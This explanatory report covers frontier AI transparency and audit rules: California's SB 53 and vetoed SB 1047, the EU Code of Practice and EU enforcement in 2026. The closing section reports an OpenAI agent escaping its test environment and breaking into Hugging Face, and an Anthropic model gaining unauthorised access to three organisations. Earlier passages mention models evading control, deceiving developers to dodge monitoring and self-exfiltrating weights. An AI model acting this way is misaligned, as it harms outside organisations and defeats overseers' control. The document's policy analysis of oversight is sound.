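# Transparency and third-party auditing requirements for frontier AI developers

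## What transparency rules and audits ask of an AI developer

Transparency and auditing requirements for frontier AI are legal duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A transparency rule requires a company to publish how it manages the risk that its models contribute to a disaster, and to report serious incidents to the government. An auditing rule requires a check by people outside the company. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Of the three, only Illinois requires outside review.

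These duties began as voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would treat as intolerable and how they would stay below that level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories to the Seoul text and places it among the lightest of the nine.

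Companies kept these promises unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker that graded developers on their Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* identifies SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, as the shift from self-regulation to statute.

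### Which models count as frontier models

Most legislators have decided which models to regulate by how much computation is used to train them. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that trains a frontier model and also meets a size threshold, which in California is $500 million in annual revenue, is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

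Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can approximate it. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts the text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a research group's guide to its own database, gives the usual rule:

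training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which processes the token, the computer multiplies a signal by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding four more. Training on the same text twice doubles the total.

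Take a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold. Training it would occupy about 35,000 chips for 100 days if each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and spent 40% of its time on useful work. Epoch AI uses this second method, calculating from chips and time, when it lacks the details of a model's design. It assumes that large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the hardware's peak speed.

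A model's design can change the answer a great deal. Many recent models are sparse: each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those active parameters enter the formula. If the trillion-parameter model activated a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. Outside estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 31. A confident estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 therefore leaves open whether the law covers the model, and deciding that in practice requires the developer's own figure.

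Compute is a proxy for capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead define frontier AI by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk. Defining frontier AI by compute and by performance can give different results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

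### Catastrophic risk and the four disclosure duties

These laws leave most of the harms that people associate with AI to other rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

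- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in share prices. The casualty threshold fell during drafting, from 100 in a July 2025 California Assembly analysis to 50 by September. The words "single incident" matter more than the number, because they exclude a model that contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred unrelated conversations but not one that helped a single attacker kill 51 people. The European Union's rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

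Four duties usually follow. An invented promise shows how they work: a developer writes, "We test for bioweapons assistance before release."

The invented promise belongs in the company's **frontier AI framework**, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds the developer watches for, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. It must also comply with the framework, which makes the promise legally binding.

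When the model comes out, the company publishes a **transparency report** that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's report also summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The public would learn from it that the bioweapons tests took place and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

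**Incident reports** go to the government. In California, they are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The range of reportable events is narrow. California developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. For the bioweapons promise, an incident report would normally arrive after the harm had occurred.

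**Whistleblower protection** lets employees report what a developer's documents leave out. For example, an employee who knows that the team cut a bioweapons test short can tell the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Such protection is common but not universal. New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act before the final text, and CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity.

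### The case for verification

Unless an employee speaks up, all the information in this system comes from the developer, an arrangement often described in the debate as companies grading their own homework. The developer chooses the bioweapons test, runs it, interprets the score, writes the summary and decides what to black out.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust a developer's assessment of its own safety, even when nobody is lying. The first is that developers cannot fully foresee the risks of what they build, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The second is that developers want to release their products, so a safety team close to a launch date may come under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early. Readers of the published summary would not be able to tell, because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether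 someone softened an unwelcome finding.

More disclosure would help only up to a point, because some of the missing detail ought to stay secret. A full account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help an attacker. If the public cannot safely see the evidence, someone has to examine it on their behalf, as company auditors do for investors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such laws, explicitly makes the comparison with accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain of this kind, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies gain the power to verify it. They add that California still needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

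### Four kinds of outside check

People use "audit" and "third-party assessment" for several different jobs. The invented promise separates them.

In an **external evaluation**, outside specialists test the model itself. They might ask it for help with the difficult steps of making a pathogen, try to get past its refusals, and judge whether the answers would be of real use to an attacker. This can catch dangers that the company's own tests missed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems before release that developers then fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders also bring different test methods, specialist knowledge and extra staff in busy periods. But the evaluators learn little about the company. They would not discover that the developer had skipped its own test, or had changed the model after they finished. Evaluations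 that reliably measure what the assessors intend also remain very hard to build, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

In a **compliance audit**, the auditor examines the developer's records rather than the model, to check whether the promised bioweapons test took place before release and on the version that the public received. An auditor with access to logs and staff could catch a test that the company skipped, ran late or ran on an older model, but would have to pass a company whose test was far too easy. Because the promise doesn't cover results, a developer could also find that the model gives dangerous help, release it anyway and still have kept its promise.

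An **adequacy assessment** addresses that gap. In it, the outsider judges whether the promise and the safeguards behind it are good enough. The assessor would ask how hard the test is, what score counts as too dangerous and what the company does when a model reaches it, and would probably fail the invented promise as it stands. On its own, an adequacy assessment of the documents would miss a company that writes an excellent framework and ignores it. The assessor also needs a standard to judge by. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing is useful only if there are meaningful standards, but CDT finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. A developer that fails can therefore dismiss the result as the evaluator's opinion.

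An **embedded evaluator** is an independent outsider who works continuously inside the company. California's proposed ASSURE Act would put outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar, voluntary plan to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. An embedded evaluator could see the bioweapons test shrink as the launch date approached. They could also notice that staff had been using the model for months beforehand, which the words "before release" do not forbid. They would still miss anything colleagues hid from them, and they could not stop a release unless they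 were also given that power.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, draws a different distinction, between producing new facts and analysing existing evidence. External evaluation produces new facts, while compliance audits and adequacy assessments mostly analyse the company's evidence. Buck thinks the two kinds of work require such different skills that one organisation need not do both, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them. This matters to legislators because a laboratory that is good at testing models for biological knowledge may not be especially good at reviewing a company's internal records.

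Any of these checks can also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They considered this the most rigorous auditing in practice as of January 2026. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception, such as doctored records of the bioweapons test. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

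### Secrets, cost and box-ticking

An audit needs deep access to be worth having, but that access is also what companies have most reason to fear, since a leak could give a competitor or a foreign government the results of years of work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Borrowing from other industries, they propose that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, that the board receive the full report, and that the public get a summary. This protects the secrets but makes it harder for the public to judge for itself. Buck calls the practice "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, because it turns private facts into a verdict that readers cannot trace back to them.

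Another objection is cost. Deeper audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues accept that automation will never remove the whole expense. They argue that participation should therefore be wide, since only the careful companies would pay under a voluntary scheme. Legislators have mostly responded by sparing smaller firms. There may also be too few competent auditors to meet a sudden demand. The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly analysed in July 2025 would have required audits of companies against their own safety protocols, but only from 2030, to give auditing, a "nascent industry", time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement.

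Box-ticking is harder to fix with time or money. A company that is regularly audited against its own commitments has a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. "We test for bioweapons assistance before release" is easier to comply with than a commitment that names the test, the pass mark and the consequence of failing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the company's chosen approach. Audits would then focus less on whether the company complies with its commitments and more on whether those commitments are adequate, which requires a standard that the company did not write.

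## California's SB 1047: the audit mandate vetoed in 2024

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have set a standard that AI developers had to meet regardless of what their own frameworks promised. It would have required outside auditors to check the largest developers against that standard every year. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

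### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, whatever the size of the company. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly estimated that the most advanced models at the time were at about a tenth of the main threshold, so the bill would at first have covered no models on the market.

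SB 1047's equivalent of catastrophic risk was "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model's own criminal conduct under limited human oversight. Other grave harms of comparable severity were included too. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

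The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework, before training a model. The protocol would have had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. A statement such as "We test for bioweapons assistance before release" would probably have been too vague. Developers would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

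The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much beyond training and testing.

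From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, assessed the company's internal controls and listed any violations, and the company would have published a redacted version of the report. The audit would have checked compliance with the statute, but because the statute required "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, the auditor would also have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. For example, an auditor who found that a bioweapons test had taken place on time would still have had to ask whether a careful developer would have relied on it.

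Audits would have begun a year before the state's binding rules for auditors were due in January 2027. Until then, auditors would have had only the "best practices" of a profession that barely existed.

The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Reportable incidents included any theft of model weights or critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was harmed. The bill's coverage of stolen weights was broader than SB 53's.

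The attorney general could sue over any violation. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction, a court order that can stop conduct before it does harm.

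### What the amendments removed

By June, the Assembly's privacy committee had turned an optional accreditation scheme into a rule that, from 2028, developers could not release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. The final bill required audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate. A damning audit report would have embarrassed the developer and alerted the attorney general, but would not by itself have blocked a release.

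Many of the other cuts came in August. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. Several match changes that Anthropic (2024) proposed in a letter of 23 July, in which it offered its support only if the legislature made all of them.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
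|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office | Abolished it, but gave its main powers to an existing agency and kept its supervisory board, enlarged from five members to nine |
| Punish companies before any harm only over a missing, ignored or misrepresented protocol, or an imminent catastrophe | Limited most fines to actual harm or imminent danger, but kept injunctions |
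| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for AI and cloud companies | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Kept 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

Other companies besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rules to feedback from startups and larger companies. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was meant to protect open-source developers, who build on models that anyone can download. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could not realistically claim an exemption for harmless models, because they had to prove a model harmless before training it. The California Assembly committee agreed that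 this made no sense, but gave the Chamber less than it wanted by abolishing the exemption, so that every covered model would need a risk assessment.

On 21 August, after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Anthropic considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed.

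### Liability, state action and audits

Most of the industry remained opposed. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models of the kind the bill targeted, said California should probably pass it.

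Researchers were also divided. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, among the supporters, with Hinton calling for "legislation with real teeth". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed the bill. Li feared it would harm open-source and academic work, while Ng and LeCun argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

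**Liability** alarmed investors and open-source developers more than any other issue. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. That was wrong even before the bill was amended, because its perjury clause applied only to knowingly lying under oath, and the final version dropped that clause. The California Chamber of Commerce made a better argument, that developers might be held liable for uses they could not control, when responsibility should rest with the person who intended the harm.

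The final text addressed part of this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and excluding harms that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled". But the protocol still had to address what others might do to a model after training, including removing its safeguards. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta did, cannot recall them. The California Assembly analysis questioned whether developers could guarantee the safety of models that others had fine-tuned. It noted that OpenAI's models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with the 13 trillion that leaked figures gave for GPT-4's original training. The amendments softened the duty from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee, but they did not remove the extra exposure of open-source developers.

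The bill's wording made that exposure hard to measure. Read literally, the definition of a covered derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap modifications that worried the committee.

Anthropic wanted the bill to rely more on liability. In July it proposed that companies write their own protocols, without state prescription, and share liability if a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop. Its own experience also gave it reason to distrust detailed rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

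OpenAI objected to regulation at the state level. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. OpenAI would leave issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight members of Congress urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

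Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, but it objected to a state being in charge of them. No amendment could have met that objection, which applied equally to a much milder state law.

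The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and it required the state's audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance. On the possibility of companies leaving California, Wiener told Fortune that the bill would apply to anyone serving Californians, wherever they had their headquarters. The bill's definition of a developer supports his claim, since it doesn't mention location, though a company could still have chosen to withhold its models from the state.

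Wiener told LAist that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. Anthropic accepted that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted they would arrive in time, since it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. OpenAI could point to voluntary commitments, an executive order and pending bills, but none of these put SB 1047's duties into federal statute.

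Audits attracted much less opposition. OpenAI did not mention them, and neither did Anthropic in its July list of changes, although the bill already mandated them. In August, Anthropic raised the concern that the prescriptive enforcement the amendments had narrowed might return through auditors, because a state agency would set binding rules for them and they would then judge "reasonable care". Anthropic noted that companies would not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, and thought the scheme could produce either clear standards and a working audit profession or audits that missed the core safety questions. In the same letter, it recommended third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

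A company that opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill could support a federal audit law without contradicting what it wrote in 2024. A company that objected to the bill's liability provisions could accept audits if the penalties were light.

### The veto and the 2025 report

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not cite OpenAI's or the investors' reasons for opposing the bill, and he did not mention audits.

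Newsom's main objection was to the threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. The bill's text supports his argument. State officials could have changed the threshold for the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would not have been covered. That was as much a reason to widen the bill as to veto it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on size thresholds.

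He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This objection is close to Ng's argument about regulating uses, and it fits a hiring tool better than a general-purpose model. The same model can draft emails for one customer and help another with a pathogen, and its developer has to choose safeguards before knowing who the customers will be. Under SB 1047, a business that only used the model to draft emails would have had no duties.

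Finally, Newsom objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. When he vetoed it, he announced a panel to produce that analysis, with members including Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, according to California Compute. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The panel became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

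The working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, as Anthropic recalled when it endorsed SB 53. Companies would disclose more about their safety practices, and others would be able to check those disclosures. The group took no position on any particular bill. It partly shared Newsom's doubts about thresholds. It considered training compute a useful first filter because a developer can measure it before release, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures for most purposes.

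The group treated third-party assessment as one of its main tools for verification, along with whistleblower protection and public reporting. It argued that outsiders bring more independence and a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff or contractors. It found that companies' terms of service could deter this work, since researchers who probed a model for dangerous behaviour risked losing access or facing legal action. It recommended a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. This would make external evaluation easier but, unlike SB 1047, would not give auditors access to a company's internal records.

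## The European Union's code of practice and its outside evaluators

The European Union wrote its own version of "trust but verify" into law before California's working group reported. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries systemic risk.

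The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code contains most of the detail that the Act leaves open about how demanding a test should be and who should run it. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every general-purpose model. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is for the makers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

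Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

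### The framework and the model report

The Safety and Security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. The first is to write a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control of a model; and "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

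For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability, at least one of them beyond what its model has reached. It describes the safeguards each level would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest level reached so far. It may continue developing or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict it or take it off the market. SB 1047 would also have blocked the release of a model that was too dangerous, but the statute set the standard, whereas under the Code the company writes and justifies its own criteria.

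At least once a year, a review checks whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. This review covers the same questions as an adequacy assessment and a compliance audit, but the company conducts it itself. The Code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate".

Before releasing a model, a signatory also prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must describe each test and its scoring, explain how the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and give all the results needed to understand the risk. Simply stating that the company tests for bioweapons assistance would not be enough. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples give an expert a fair chance of noticing if the questions were too easy. The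 company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It does not have to approve the report. The company may submit it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report every six months.

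### Incident reports

The deadline for a first incident report depends on what the model directly or indirectly contributed to. It is counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
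| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is shorter, but the Code covers more kinds of incidents, including theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody is hurt. The company must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model was involved.

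### What outside evaluators can see

In addition to running its own tests, a developer that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. These evaluators do not audit the developer's compliance. They must know the relevant field, have experience testing models and keep the developer's information confidential. They must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. The developer chooses them but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

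Under the Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, be able to see a model's internal signals and its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens reveals little about what it knows. Testing that version shows what an attacker could get by bypassing the refusals. Evaluators also need computing power, engineering help, past test results and enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the test.

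A company can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create materially different routes to harm, and it must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify, but a flagship that outperforms all earlier models should not. The company makes the comparison itself, and a model on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment.

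The other exception applies to a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If competent evaluators are as scarce as California's legislators feared when they drafted SB 53, companies could legitimately use this exception often.

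After a model's release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to test its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. This protection is close to the safe harbour that California's working group had recommended a month earlier, but it covers only evaluators to whom the company gives access.

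### Reporting to a regulator instead of the public

Signatories include outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish them. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

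California relies much more on publication, with redactions. The European arrangement suits evidence that is too dangerous to publish. It also lets the AI Office compare several companies' unredacted tests, which the public cannot do.

Relying so heavily on one office is a weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. The chapter's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone, and for higher pay and faster hiring to compete with the companies. If the Office's few specialists miss a flaw in a test, outside scientists may never get the chance to find it.

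Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even full access would leave a gap. Developers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This slightly overstates the case for signatories, who must justify their risk criteria in the framework and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But she is right about disclosure to the public, and different companies' criteria remain hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

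### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's September 2026 list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). xAI therefore accepted the rule on outside evaluators, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

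Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about outside evaluators, because Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not require outside testers, while the Code makes outside testing the default. Meta must still comply with Article 55, and if it relies on its own staff, it may have to convince the AI Office that their testing is good enough.

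Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Companies could decline, as Meta did, though the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines made declining less attractive. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, are not signatories either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before that date have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

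The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change this timetable. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content. The lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna warned companies not to treat the delays as a general relaxation, since the duties for general-purpose models and the new enforcement powers remained in place.

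Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing.

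The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test on its behalf, after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. These experts would be more independent than the Code's evaluators because the Commission chooses them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what developers did with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies.

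In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the office was still questioning the two companies in late November.

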